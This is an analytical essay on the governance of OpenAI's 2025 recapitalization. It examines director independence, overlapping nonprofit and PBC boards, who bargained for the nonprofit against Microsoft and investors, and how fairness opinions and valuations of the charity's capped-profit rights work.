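OpenAI's website described eight of the nine directors, all except Altman, as independent. The page doesn't define "independent", but it seems to mean that the director doesn't work for OpenAI.

The MOU requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent and sets two conditions for independence. An independent director can't be an employee or a manager, and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment", as determined by the PBC's board. At closing, every PBC director except Altman met the first condition. Obsolete argued that Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi plausibly failed the second. If they did, only four of the eight directors were independent, one short of the required majority.

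But the PBC's board makes the decision, and the attorneys general apparently accepted its view, so directors with business ties to OpenAI helped decide whether such ties matter. Whitmer thinks the wording still has some value because it goes beyond the usual idea of independence and gives the attorneys general a way to ask for more independent directors later.

Under Delaware law, a judge makes the final decision on whether a director has a material interest or relationship that creates a conflict. Which OpenAI directors had conflicts depends on whether a seat on the PBC's board or business with OpenAI disqualifies a nonprofit director, and no court has decided either question.

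| Test | Board | Directors who pass at closing | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's own description | Nonprofit | All except Altman | 8 of 9 |
| The MOU, if only employment matters | PBC | All except Altman | 7 of 8 |
| The MOU, if the listed business ties matter too | PBC | Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Seligman, Summers | 4 of 8 |
| Delaware law, if neither PBC seats nor customer and market ties disqualify | Nonprofit | All except Altman | 8 of 9 |
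| Delaware law, if the listed business ties disqualify but PBC seats don't | Nonprofit | The same four and Kolter | 5 of 9 |
| Delaware law, if PBC seats disqualify | Nonprofit | Kolter | 1 of 9 |

The legal effect of the board's vote depends on which count is right. If five of the nine directors were disinterested, the amended section 144 didn't require a committee, and the properly informed approval of those five could protect the deal. But if even one of the five had an undisclosed conflict, the disinterested directors weren't a majority, and the statute did require a committee. If Kolter was the only disinterested director, the nonprofit couldn't have met that requirement without appointing another disinterested director.

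The legal argument is mostly about the PBC seats. The press has focused more on the business ties, but the vote might still qualify even if a judge counted all of those ties against the directors.

### The case for sharing directors

OpenAI says it gave the two entities nearly the same board so that the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success would advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". Taylor told the court that the nonprofit and the PBC have the same mission. Whitmer, although a critic, agreed that large overlaps are common within a corporate family. They can also reduce friction, because the people who set the nonprofit's goals also take part in the PBC's decisions. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete, pointed out that dual directors, as directors of the charity, owe a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce.

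These are good arguments about running an AI company. If the board is deciding whether to delay a risky model, the two entities should have the same goal, and the PBC's charter requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety and security matters.

Dividing the stock is a different kind of decision because a dollar of stock held by the charity has to serve its mission, whereas Microsoft or an employee can spend the same dollar on anything. If the mission were the only consideration, the directors should have given the charity as much stock as they could while still raising the capital OpenAI needed. But outside safety and security, PBC directors also have to weigh what stockholders want, so the shared mission doesn't remove the conflict over money.

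The comparison with other corporate families fails for a similar reason. When a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the same people can safely sit on both boards because whatever the subsidiary gains belongs to the parent. But the nonprofit owns only 26% of the PBC, so if it gives up a dollar to the PBC, it gets back 26 cents through its shares.

When the directors voted on the nonprofit's behalf, they knew they would soon answer to the PBC's new stockholders, and pushing hard for the charity would have meant starting that job in a dispute with them. OpenAI could reply that the directors did not yet owe those stockholders anything. That reply has some force because investors in the old partnership had signed agreements putting the mission first. OpenAI's position is also stronger because nobody has shown that most of its board held equity as the Kirby directors did.

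Critics object mainly to what happens after the closing. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign against the restructuring, told Obsolete that the overlap significantly undermines the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove PBC directors. To use that power, the nonprofit's directors would often have to fire themselves or their colleagues. The law professor Ellen Aprill worries more about temptation than about rules. With so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", she said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, went further and described the PBC directors' duty as maximizing profits, which is an overstatement because they must also weigh the company's public purpose.

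Whitmer would have preferred roughly the opposite, with about two shared directors and the rest separate. Two people could carry information between the boards and prevent most misunderstandings, so avoiding fragmented governance doesn't seem to require eight shared directors. Even if it did, OpenAI's argument is about how to govern the PBC once it exists, so the nonprofit could have let people with no future role at the PBC set the charity's stake and then given the two entities the same board.

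### The risk of too much independence

Most critics of the overlap fear that the nonprofit's directors will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that directors like these may also go too far in resisting investors. They study companies where "self-appointed mission guardians" can override investors for the sake of a mission. Such directors are hard to replace or to reward for doing the job well, so they may hurt both investors and their own mission.

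The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed on a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's wouldn't renew the license of its Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel forever, which the directors had tried to stop.

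The second example is OpenAI itself. According to Fried and Reiter, firing Altman in 2023 nearly destroyed the company, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had opposed him were leaving. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors.

Two cases are limited evidence, and the OpenAI one is disputed. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the firing, so it may not be an example of directors pursuing a mission too hard. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The paper leaves open whether society would be better off without such directors at OpenAI.

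Still, it offers a better argument for overlapping boards than OpenAI's own. Directors who also serve the PBC have to think about its investors, which makes reckless decisions less likely. But this argument applies much less to a single negotiation than to continuing power over a company. Independent negotiators for the charity could only have refused a deal, not forced terms on Microsoft, which had the power to block the restructuring. Refusing might have lost OpenAI some of its funding, but that would have hurt both sides.

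### Board changes since the closing

The nonprofit has added three directors since the recapitalization. Two of them, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, head banks and joined in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both sit on the nonprofit and PBC boards, and both banks are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, that leaves only three of the PBC's nine directors without a business tie: Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman. The group therefore calls the PBC "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement for an independent majority, though it accepts that the PBC complies if employment is the only tie that counts.

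The MOU also gave the nonprofit until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on its board. The OpenAI Foundation met that deadline, announcing Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. Like Kolter, he attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

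OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to the nonprofit's board alone, which suggested that someone would leave the PBC's board. It appointed a new person instead, so the number of dual directors has risen since the closing, from eight of nine to nine of eleven.

Christiano has kept his government post, and the announcement says that in that role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. OpenAI has published no similar statement about how the directors who voted on the recapitalization would handle conflicts. The MOU requires dual directors to take annual training on their duties to each entity. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, so a PBC officer helps teach directors their duties to the nonprofit.

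*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes Christiano's role as supporting safety oversight. He had no part in setting the charity's stake, but his appointment may matter the next time the nonprofit and the PBC have to agree on something involving money, such as a change to the nonprofit's rights before a stock-market listing. If the board finds both Kolter and Christiano disinterested, the nonprofit now has the two directors it needs for a committee.

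## Who negotiated for the nonprofit

In 2025 the nonprofit may have had only one director who could have sat on a special committee. OpenAI has not disclosed any committee for the recapitalization or named anyone whose only job was to bargain for the charity, though there may have been such a person. The talks with Microsoft, which filings and testimony from *Musk v. Altman* describe in some detail, are the best evidence that anyone bargained hard.

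### What makes a special committee work

A committee has to start early because the first number proposed tends to set the range for everything after it. A committee that arrives late ends up arguing over small changes to terms that other people chose. By then the company may also have signed contracts that leave less to bargain over.

The full board should give the committee a written mandate. If the mandate allows members to negotiate, they can demand better terms, propose a different deal or decide that doing nothing is best. If it only allows them to evaluate, they can accept or reject the offer, and they will tend to ask whether it is tolerable rather than whether they could get more.

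The members also need to choose their own lawyers and bankers. Management's advisers may be honest, but management hired them and can hire them again. An adviser who works only for the committee can recommend refusing a deal without upsetting a more important client.

A committee's power to refuse a deal starts with a promise from the board not to go ahead without the committee's approval. Even with that promise, a committee may be unable to refuse if its members believe the company will run out of money without the deal, and the other side will usually notice this.

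Good records let an outsider check how the negotiation was conducted. If the minutes show that a committee turned down two offers and then got a better one, a judge can infer a lot about the bargaining. The minutes are much less useful if they give only the final terms, or if someone with divided loyalties wrote them.

A Tesla committee failed on several of these points when it set Elon Musk's 2018 pay plan. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of the plan, so the defendants had to prove that the plan was entirely fair (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Tornetta v. Musk*, 2024). Tesla's stockholders had approved the plan, which could have shifted the burden of proof to the challenger. But Tesla had wrongly told them that key directors were independent and had left out details about the process, so the burden stayed with the defendants.

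The judge concluded that nobody had meaningfully negotiated any of the plan's terms. Todd Maron, Tesla's general counsel, was a main go-between for Musk and the committee, and the judge couldn't tell whose side Maron thought he was on. Maron had also drafted many of the documents that the defendants cited as proof of a fair process. He called the process "cooperative". One director, Ehrenpreis, testified that "We were not on different sides of things", and another admitted that there had been no "positional negotiation".

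In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's Tesla pay plan because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy, but the Court of Chancery's opinion is still a useful guide to what a judge looks for. Tesla's committee could fail without bribery because its members thought they and Musk wanted the same thing. OpenAI similarly defends its shared directors by appealing to a single mission, but people who believe they are on the same side are unlikely to bargain hard over stock.

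A conflicted person can also weaken a negotiation by talking to both sides. When Tesla bought the solar company SolarCity, Musk was a major investor in both. He talked with SolarCity and with Tesla's financial adviser without the Tesla board's knowledge, according to a Delaware court opinion. Musk won the lawsuit over the deal, mainly because the judge found the price fair. But SolarCity's shares, unlike the nonprofit's old profit rights, traded on a stock exchange, so the judge had a market price to start from.

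### How the talks went

In October 2024 Taylor promised that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake" in any restructuring, Fortune (2024) reported. That month OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including SoftBank, Microsoft and Thrive Capital. In March 2025 it raised another $40 billion in a round led by SoftBank. The contracts for both rounds specified how much equity investors would get when OpenAI converted, according to a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times.

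The newest investors had their equity terms in writing, while the nonprofit had only a general promise. An early committee is supposed to prevent this. If the nonprofit had appointed one in the autumn of 2024, its members could have insisted on settling the nonprofit's share before OpenAI promised stock to anyone else.

Altman's own stake was also under discussion at that point. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the restructuring would give him equity, although he had told staff in September that there were no plans for a "giant equity stake". He says he ended up with no direct stake.

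GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. They show Microsoft and OpenAI negotiating the restructuring, which OpenAI called "Project Watershed" internally, as two parties with a bank on each side. The nonprofit doesn't appear in GeekWire's account of the talks as a third party with its own position. The documents are a partial record, since Musk's lawyers chose them to support his case.

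By May 2025 Microsoft was the main holdout. Its contract gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030, and people with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that Microsoft was offering to take less equity in return for access to technology developed after that date. Four months later, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) called the negotiations "painful".

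OpenAI and Microsoft signed a preliminary agreement on 11 September and gave themselves 45 days to finish. It set Microsoft's stake at 32.5%, which new shares from the SoftBank round later diluted to about 27%. *OpenAI’s deal with Microsoft could pave the way for a potential IPO* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Taylor also announced on 11 September that the nonprofit would get more than $100 billion of equity, or at least 20% of a company worth $500 billion. The final figure of 26% is consistent with that, so the announcements don't show whether anyone negotiated a larger stake for the nonprofit during the last seven weeks.

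The final agreement also gave Microsoft rights to technology developed after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9* (2026).

OpenAI gave California's attorney general formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. The MOU of 27 October was still conditional on approval by the nonprofit's board, and the deal closed the next day. The directors may already have voted, which would make the condition a formality. If they hadn't, they had about a day to vote, after Microsoft and SoftBank had agreed.

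### Who spoke for the nonprofit alone

OpenAI says it completed the recapitalization after nearly a year of dialogue with the two attorneys general. It has not said who made proposals to the other holders on the nonprofit's behalf, who received them, or whether the nonprofit's board ever rejected an offer.

Law firms often advertise their work on large deals, so their announcements suggest who had a lawyer. Arnold & Porter (2025) represented Microsoft in the recapitalization. Sullivan & Cromwell advised "OpenAI" on the Microsoft partnership and the purchase of Microsoft's cloud services, and its announcement doesn't list the nonprofit as a separate client. Of the three firms, only Pillsbury (2025) says it worked "on behalf of the public beneficiaries" of the nonprofit, and its client was Delaware's attorney general. The nonprofit may have had a lawyer who never announced the work, but OpenAI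 has since had good reason to mention one and has not.

The signature on the MOU, which cleared the way for the business to change owners, also suggests that the nonprofit relied on the company's lawyers. In the copy published by the California Attorney General, Renny Hwang, deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, signed for the nonprofit "on behalf of OpenAI, Inc." OpenAI OpCo is the operating company that runs the business.

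The nonprofit may have had to borrow a lawyer because, according to Luciano-Adams, it had no full-time employees until recently. Nothing public suggests that Hwang lacked authority to sign or helped set the 26%. Still, a charity exchanging rights for $130 billion of stock could have afforded its own lawyer for a few months. If it had one, that lawyer would have been the natural person to sign.

The trial in the spring of 2026 was the best chance to learn more, because Taylor, Altman and Nadella all testified. According to live notes for The Verge by Lopatto (2026), Taylor said the recapitalization had let the nonprofit do more because it could now sell equity to pay for its work. Neither those notes nor the other press accounts of Taylor's testimony mention a committee. This omission is weak evidence, because reporters leave out a lot and could easily skip a lawyer's question about board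 procedure.

The judge had also limited what the jury could hear about OpenAI's negotiations with the two attorneys general. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) let OpenAI's witnesses mention that they had negotiated, but not the specifics or the outcome, because she wanted to avoid a "mini-trial" on the subject. This explains why the trial revealed little about any concessions the attorneys general won for the charity, but not the lack of evidence about a committee, since that part of the order didn't stop anyone from describing how the nonprofit's own board had worked.

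OpenAI's directors had handled a smaller conflict before. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified about an earlier deal with a company in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a financial interest. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that both men disclosed their interests and didn't vote. Recusal works well when only two directors have a conflict. In the recapitalization, eight of the nine directors were about to join the other board, so the nonprofit would probably have needed new directors.

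OpenAI had time to find people without conflicts to negotiate for the nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general opened her review on 9 October 2024 (Delaware News, 2025), more than a year before the deal closed. From then on, OpenAI knew that an official with the power to sue would examine the charity's side of the deal.

According to 80,000 Hours, the charity's share grew beyond the roughly 10% to 20% first proposed. That increase is the best sign that someone pressed the charity's case. The credit may belong to the directors, the attorneys general, or the campaigners who spent months arguing that the early figures were too low. OpenAI hasn't published anything that would let an outsider tell which.

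### The pressure to close

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it could block the recapitalization. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 in the court filings. Under the terms it describes, "major decisions", including changes to the company's structure, needed approval from limited partners (the outside investors) who had together contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, enough to decide the vote alone.

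Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified in a deposition that these rights covered the change to a PBC. At trial, GeekWire reported, he acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the for-profit's capital and said that it had never rejected a request for approval. Even unused, the veto gave Microsoft leverage, because OpenAI had to offer terms that Microsoft would accept.

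OpenAI also had a deadline, because the SoftBank financing depended on the recapitalization closing by the end of 2025. A few days before the closing, SoftBank reportedly approved the last $22.5 billion of the $40 billion announced in March, on the condition that OpenAI finish the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Taylor testified that the restructuring was also a condition of Thrive's investment, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*.

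The Financial Times reported that investors in OpenAI's two recent funding rounds could also take back some or all of their cash if the conversion didn't happen. OpenAI's executives were confident that investors would accept a delay, and a person close to the company said it couldn't have raised $40 billion with capped profits anyway.

A deadline like this helps anyone whose consent is necessary, and the deal needed approval from the nonprofit's board as well as Microsoft. In principle, the nonprofit could have told investors and employees that it would agree at 30% but not at 26%, and let them decide whether to risk losing SoftBank's money by arguing for another five or six weeks.

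The threat would have been risky. The nonprofit's old profit rights were worth more if OpenAI could keep raising money, so a failed deal would have hurt the charity along with everyone else. Investors might also have guessed that its directors would give in. But Microsoft held out for months despite facing some of the same risk, since it owned a large claim on OpenAI and depended on its technology. The main difference is that Microsoft's negotiators worked only for Microsoft, while the directors who would have had to make the charity's threat were also responsible for the company that needed the cash.

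OpenAI was also partly responsible for the deadline. It agreed to SoftBank's condition in March 2025, when the nonprofit's board controlled the whole enterprise and nobody had announced what the charity would receive. A negotiator acting only for the nonprofit might have accepted the condition to get the money, but would have had a strong reason to ask for a minimum stake for the charity in the same contract.

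### What bargaining with Microsoft could protect

OpenAI's defenders can point out that Microsoft was an adversary in the negotiations. Nadella testified that Microsoft was responsible to its own shareholders and negotiated the best deal it could get. He was talking mainly about the earlier investments, but there is no reason to think Microsoft was more generous in 2025. The talks lasted many months, and the two sides' banks produced valuations that differed by a factor of two or more. Microsoft ended up with a smaller percentage than before, although without a cap. Nadella suggested that Microsoft could have expected a larger stake if OpenAI had become a regular company rather than a PBC.

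Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's board weakens this defense a little. When OpenAI was replacing its directors in 2023, Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to Microsoft's executives and asked, "can you guys live with it?" All three were on the nonprofit's board when the 2025 deal closed. But Nadella testified that he was only making suggestions, and that only one of the 14 people Microsoft put forward, Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board. Relations between the companies had also cooled by 2025.

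I think there is enough evidence to accept that OpenAI and Microsoft bargained hard over how much of the company Microsoft would get. But someone still had to divide the rest among the nonprofit, employees and the other investors, and we can learn little about that from the talks with Microsoft.

The table below shows why. The first row is the actual result at a valuation of $500 billion, and the other rows are hypothetical.

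| Outcome | Microsoft | The nonprofit | Employees and other investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual result | 27% ($135 billion) | 26% ($130 billion) | 47% ($235 billion) |
| Microsoft gives up 5 points, and the others share them in proportion | 22% ($110 billion) | 27.8% ($139 billion) | 50.2% ($251 billion) |
| Microsoft gives up 5 points, and none go to the nonprofit | 22% ($110 billion) | 26% ($130 billion) | 52% ($260 billion) |
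| Microsoft gives up nothing, and the nonprofit gets 5 points from the others | 27% ($135 billion) | 31% ($155 billion) | 42% ($210 billion) |

If OpenAI's negotiators had reduced Microsoft's stake by another five percentage points, the nonprofit might have gained $9 billion or nothing. It could have gained $25 billion without any further concession from Microsoft, but employees and other investors would have received less. Microsoft had no direct reason to care how they and the nonprofit divided the remaining equity. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he had little idea what the nonprofit did, which suggests that its share was not a major topic between the two companies.

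Microsoft's bargaining may have helped the nonprofit indirectly. Microsoft wanted the deal to survive review by the attorneys general, so it had some reason to want the nonprofit to get enough to satisfy them. Any stock OpenAI withheld from Microsoft also left more for everyone else. But neither effect replaces a negotiator for the nonprofit, because the amount that would satisfy an attorney general could be well below the most the other holders would have conceded.

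On the other side of the second split, the recent investors had contracts. No one has identified a separate negotiator for employees, but the managers running the restructuring were employees themselves and needed to keep their staff happy. If the contracts left little room to change the recent investors' equity, much of the remaining choice was between giving equity to the charity and giving it to employees and early investors. In making that choice, a director's duty to the charity would conflict most with a wish to get along with management.

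The nonprofit's board, which was OpenAI's board at the time, also had a power it could trade in the negotiation. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati explain in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that under the old agreement, Microsoft could lose access to future models if OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI. Under the new agreement, an independent panel must make that decision, and Microsoft keeps its rights through 2032 whatever the panel decides.

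The Financial Times reported in May that Microsoft was offering to give up equity in exchange for longer access to OpenAI's technology, and the offer may still have stood in the autumn. Any stock Microsoft gave up became available to all the other holders, although it was partly payment for the charity's board giving up one of its powers. A negotiator for the nonprofit could have made a good case that the charity should get that stock first. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone did.

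David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, said the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2025 without adequately evaluating what it got in return. He based this opinion on facts Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, so it isn't independent evidence of what the directors did. When Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the charity's stake was now worth about $200 billion, Schizer answered that the charity could have had more if the board had done its job, Piedmont Exedra reported. The size of the stake can't settle that disagreement, but minutes or emails showing that someone asked for more than 26% for the charity, and how the other holders replied, would help a great deal.

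## Financial advisers and fairness opinions

The nonprofit's directors needed some idea of what its old profit rights were worth before they could ask for more than 26%. OpenAI says the directors had independent financial advisers. It has not named those advisers, disclosed their fees or said whether they gave the board a fairness opinion, a banker's letter stating that a deal's terms are financially fair to a named party.

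A fairness opinion would show that someone with financial training had examined the charity's side of the exchange. It would be weaker evidence that the charity got a good price, partly because of how banks prepare these opinions and because the charity's old rights were unusually hard to value.

### How a bank prepares a fairness opinion

American boards began routinely asking for fairness opinions after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, for agreeing to sell it without properly informing themselves about its value. The law almost never requires an opinion, according to the Journal of Accountancy, but directors who have one can point to it if someone later accuses them of carelessness. *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019)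 describes an opinion as effectively mandatory before a board accepts a takeover offer.

The board or its special committee hires an investment bank under a contract that sets the fee and the question the bank must answer, including whom the terms have to be fair to. In *Oberly*, for example, Merrill Lynch gave an opinion on fairness to Alleghany, not to the Kirby foundation.

Managers then give the bank the company's accounts, contracts and financial forecasts. The bank normally assumes that this material is accurate and complete. That is a weakness in any deal that managers want to close, and it would have mattered more than usual for OpenAI. A forecast with less chance of enormous profits lowers the value of ordinary shares, but it lowers the value of a right to profits above a cap much faster. So a cautious forecast makes a given percentage of stock look like a better trade for the charity.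 (Nothing public suggests that anyone adjusted OpenAI's forecasts for this purpose.)

Bankers usually value a business in three ways:

- **Discounted cash flow.** The bank forecasts the cash the business will produce each year and reduces each amount to allow for delay and risk. Cash of *C* that arrives in *t* years is worth *C*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is the discount rate.
- **Comparable companies.** The bank finds similar companies with a stock-market price, works out how many times their revenue or profit investors pay for them, and applies that multiple.
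- **Past deals.** The bank does the same with the prices that buyers paid for whole companies.

A discounted cash flow valuation is very sensitive to the discount rate. Suppose a business will produce $10 billion of cash next year and 4% more every year after that. Its value is $10 billion divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. At a discount rate of 9% the business is worth $200 billion, and at 8% it is worth $250 billion. Two competent bankers could easily choose discount rates one percentage point apart.

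A bank tries several discount rates and multiples and reports a range for each method. It often draws the ranges as bars on a single chart with a line at the deal price, so that directors can see whether the price falls inside them. A committee of the bank's staff typically reviews the work. The opinion letter runs to a few pages, most of which list what the bank assumed and did not check. The bank concludes in one sentence that, as of the letter's date and subject to those assumptions, the terms are fair to its client from a financial point of view.

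### What a fair price leaves open

Suppose a bank decides that a charity's rights are worth between $90 billion and $180 billion. It could honestly call either $95 billion or $175 billion a fair price, even though a good negotiator for the charity would spend months fighting over that $80 billion difference.

A bank giving a fairness opinion doesn't say that its client got the best available price. It usually states that it has no view on whether the client should do the deal or how the deal compares with the alternatives, and it doesn't look for other buyers unless the client asks. So a standard fairness opinion wouldn't meet the "reasonable effort" part of California's section 5233. The nonprofit's board would have needed separate advice on keeping the old profit rights, or on how large a stake the investors would have accepted.

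A fairness opinion can also be hasty. In *Weinberger*, the case about directors who sat on both sides of a buyout, Lehman Brothers prepared one for UOP's board in a few days for $150,000, and its bankers brought the letter to the board meeting with the price left blank. The Delaware Supreme Court objected that nobody had told UOP's minority stockholders how cursory the work was.

### One unobservable number

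The nonprofit's old rights were harder to value than an ordinary company because most of their value depended on an unlikely but enormous success. The following example is invented and far simpler than OpenAI's real contracts.

Investors and employees can collect at most $1 trillion in total, and the nonprofit takes everything above that. The business ends up worth either $300 billion or $10 trillion. In the first case the nonprofit gets nothing, and in the second it gets $9 trillion. If *p* is the chance of the large outcome, then, in billions of dollars:

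- the nonprofit's expected payout is 9,000*p*;
- the expected value of the whole business is 300(1 − *p*) + 10,000*p*.

Dividing the first amount by the second gives the percentage of ordinary stock that would match the nonprofit's old rights.

| Chance of the large outcome | Expected value of the business | Nonprofit's expected payout | Matching share of stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $349 billion | $45 billion | 13% |
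| 1% | $397 billion | $90 billion | 23% |
| 2% | $494 billion | $180 billion | 36% |
| 5% | $785 billion | $450 billion | 57% |

In this example, a 26% stake is worth the same as the old rights if the chance of huge success is about 1.2%. Two people who agree about everything else could still disagree about the stake, with one finding it generous because they put that chance at 0.5% and the other finding it far too low because they put it at 2%. Nobody can observe the chance or learn it from experience, since OpenAI will succeed or fail only once.

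The nonprofit's stake depends on how much of the company's average value comes from the most extreme successes, and the price investors pay for shares reflects only what they think that average is. Suppose investors value the whole business at $500 billion. If the small outcome is $300 billion, that price implies a 2.1% chance of the large outcome and a matching stake of 37%. If the small outcome is $400 billion, the same price implies only a 1% chance and a matching stake of 19%.

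A bank could use a more sophisticated method and value the nonprofit's right with a standard option-pricing formula. The right resembled a call option, which pays nothing until an asset's value passes a set level. But these formulas require an estimate of how widely the asset's value might swing, and for a private AI company that estimate is another guess about the same extreme outcomes.

The example leaves out the time value of money, the nonprofit's small capped stake, the new warrant and the benefit to the nonprofit of having money sooner. Including these would change the percentages, but an honest bank could still make very different splits look fair by changing an input that nobody can check.

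A bank also has to know which rights it is valuing. When OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, lawyers disagreed about whether the charity had to receive extra compensation for giving up that control. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, said that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of the investment firm Hangar Management, said that a buyer had no legal obligation to pay for control separately.

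That dispute became less important in May 2025, when the nonprofit's board decided to keep control. OpenAI's lawyers then told California's attorney general that he had no reason to order the valuation that a group of nonprofits and labor leaders had requested, because it assumed a change of control that wasn't going to happen. But the board gave up its power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and a bank that valued only the nonprofit's profit rights would have given that power no value.

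### Who advised whom

Five parties to the deal or its review had advisers. Three of the banks are known only from partial identification or reports by OpenAI or the press.

| Client | Adviser | Known task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Goldman Sachs, by press report | Working out Microsoft's stake |
| Microsoft | Morgan Stanley, by press report | Working out Microsoft's stake |
| The nonprofit's board | Unnamed "independent financial advisors" | Advising on the recapitalization |
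| Delaware's attorney general | Moelis & Company | Analyzing the deal for the state |
| California's attorney general | Unnamed advisers | Helping with the state's review |

None of these parties has published an adviser's fee or a fairness opinion.

The Wall Street Journal reported the Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley hires in October 2024. *Microsoft and OpenAI are haggling over the tech giant's stake* (Confino, 2024) reports that the banks had to work out how Microsoft's roughly $13.75 billion investment would convert into shares. Goldman's known task therefore concerned Microsoft's portion, and nothing public shows that the bank also advised on dividing the rest among the charity, employees and other investors.

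Goldman may still have been one of the nonprofit's advisers. In 2024 the nonprofit's board ran the whole enterprise, so a bank that worked for "OpenAI" was in a sense already working for the charity. But if the board relied on Goldman alone, its adviser was hardly independent, because the same bank was helping the company close its deal with Microsoft. The board could also have hired a second bank that OpenAI has never mentioned. The adviser's name might be in the exhibits from *Musk v. Altman*, but it isn't in OpenAI's public account of its structure.

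OpenAI has changed how it describes the advisers' job. In December 2024 it promised that the nonprofit would receive shares at "a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors". After the closing, it said only that such advisers had advised the board and that the board had approved the terms. An adviser who determines a valuation is responsible for the number, whereas one who advises a board may have presented a wide range and let the directors choose. The change may just be loose wording, though OpenAI was more specific about the 2019 appraisal of the nonprofit's assets, which it said the nonprofit's board had solicited.

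The best hint of a formal fairness opinion is a phrase in the MOU. The California Attorney General relied on several representations by OpenAI in agreeing not to object, including that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. That is close to the standard wording of a fairness opinion, so the drafter may have worked from one. But the MOU doesn't mention an opinion, and corporate lawyers know the phrase well enough to use it without one.

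The two states' advisers are separate from the board's. Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that by May 2025 Delaware was looking for a bank to help complete an independent valuation of OpenAI's assets. Analysts from Moelis and lawyers from Pillsbury then supported the state's fraud and consumer protection director, Owen Lefkon, in talks with OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025).

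80,000 Hours wrote that both attorneys general hired financial advisers to confirm that the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. The Delaware Department of Justice described the job of its adviser, Moelis, more neutrally, as analyzing the transaction. It has not announced what Moelis concluded.

No appraiser has publicly confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value, but the nonprofit's advisers or Moelis may have done so privately. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) therefore goes too far in stating that "no independent appraiser confirmed" the value, since it gives no evidence that they didn't. Aguilar and Bracy, who wrote the article in July 2026, are leaders of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups. They also warn investors that a court or regulator could still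 order the company to transfer more equity to the charity. The coalition wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks before it sells shares to the public.

### Fees and other conflicts

A bank that advises on a deal often earns most of its fee only if the deal closes. Suppose a bank will receive $2 million for delivering a fairness opinion and another $30 million at closing. The $2 million doesn't depend on what the bank concludes, but the bank will probably lose the $30 million if it calls the terms unfair.

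A contingent fee rewards a bank for completing a deal, and defenders of such fees point out that the client usually wants a deal too. The arrangement suits a company looking for a buyer, but it is less suitable for a charity deciding whether to give up rights it already owns, because useful advice to the charity could be to keep them.

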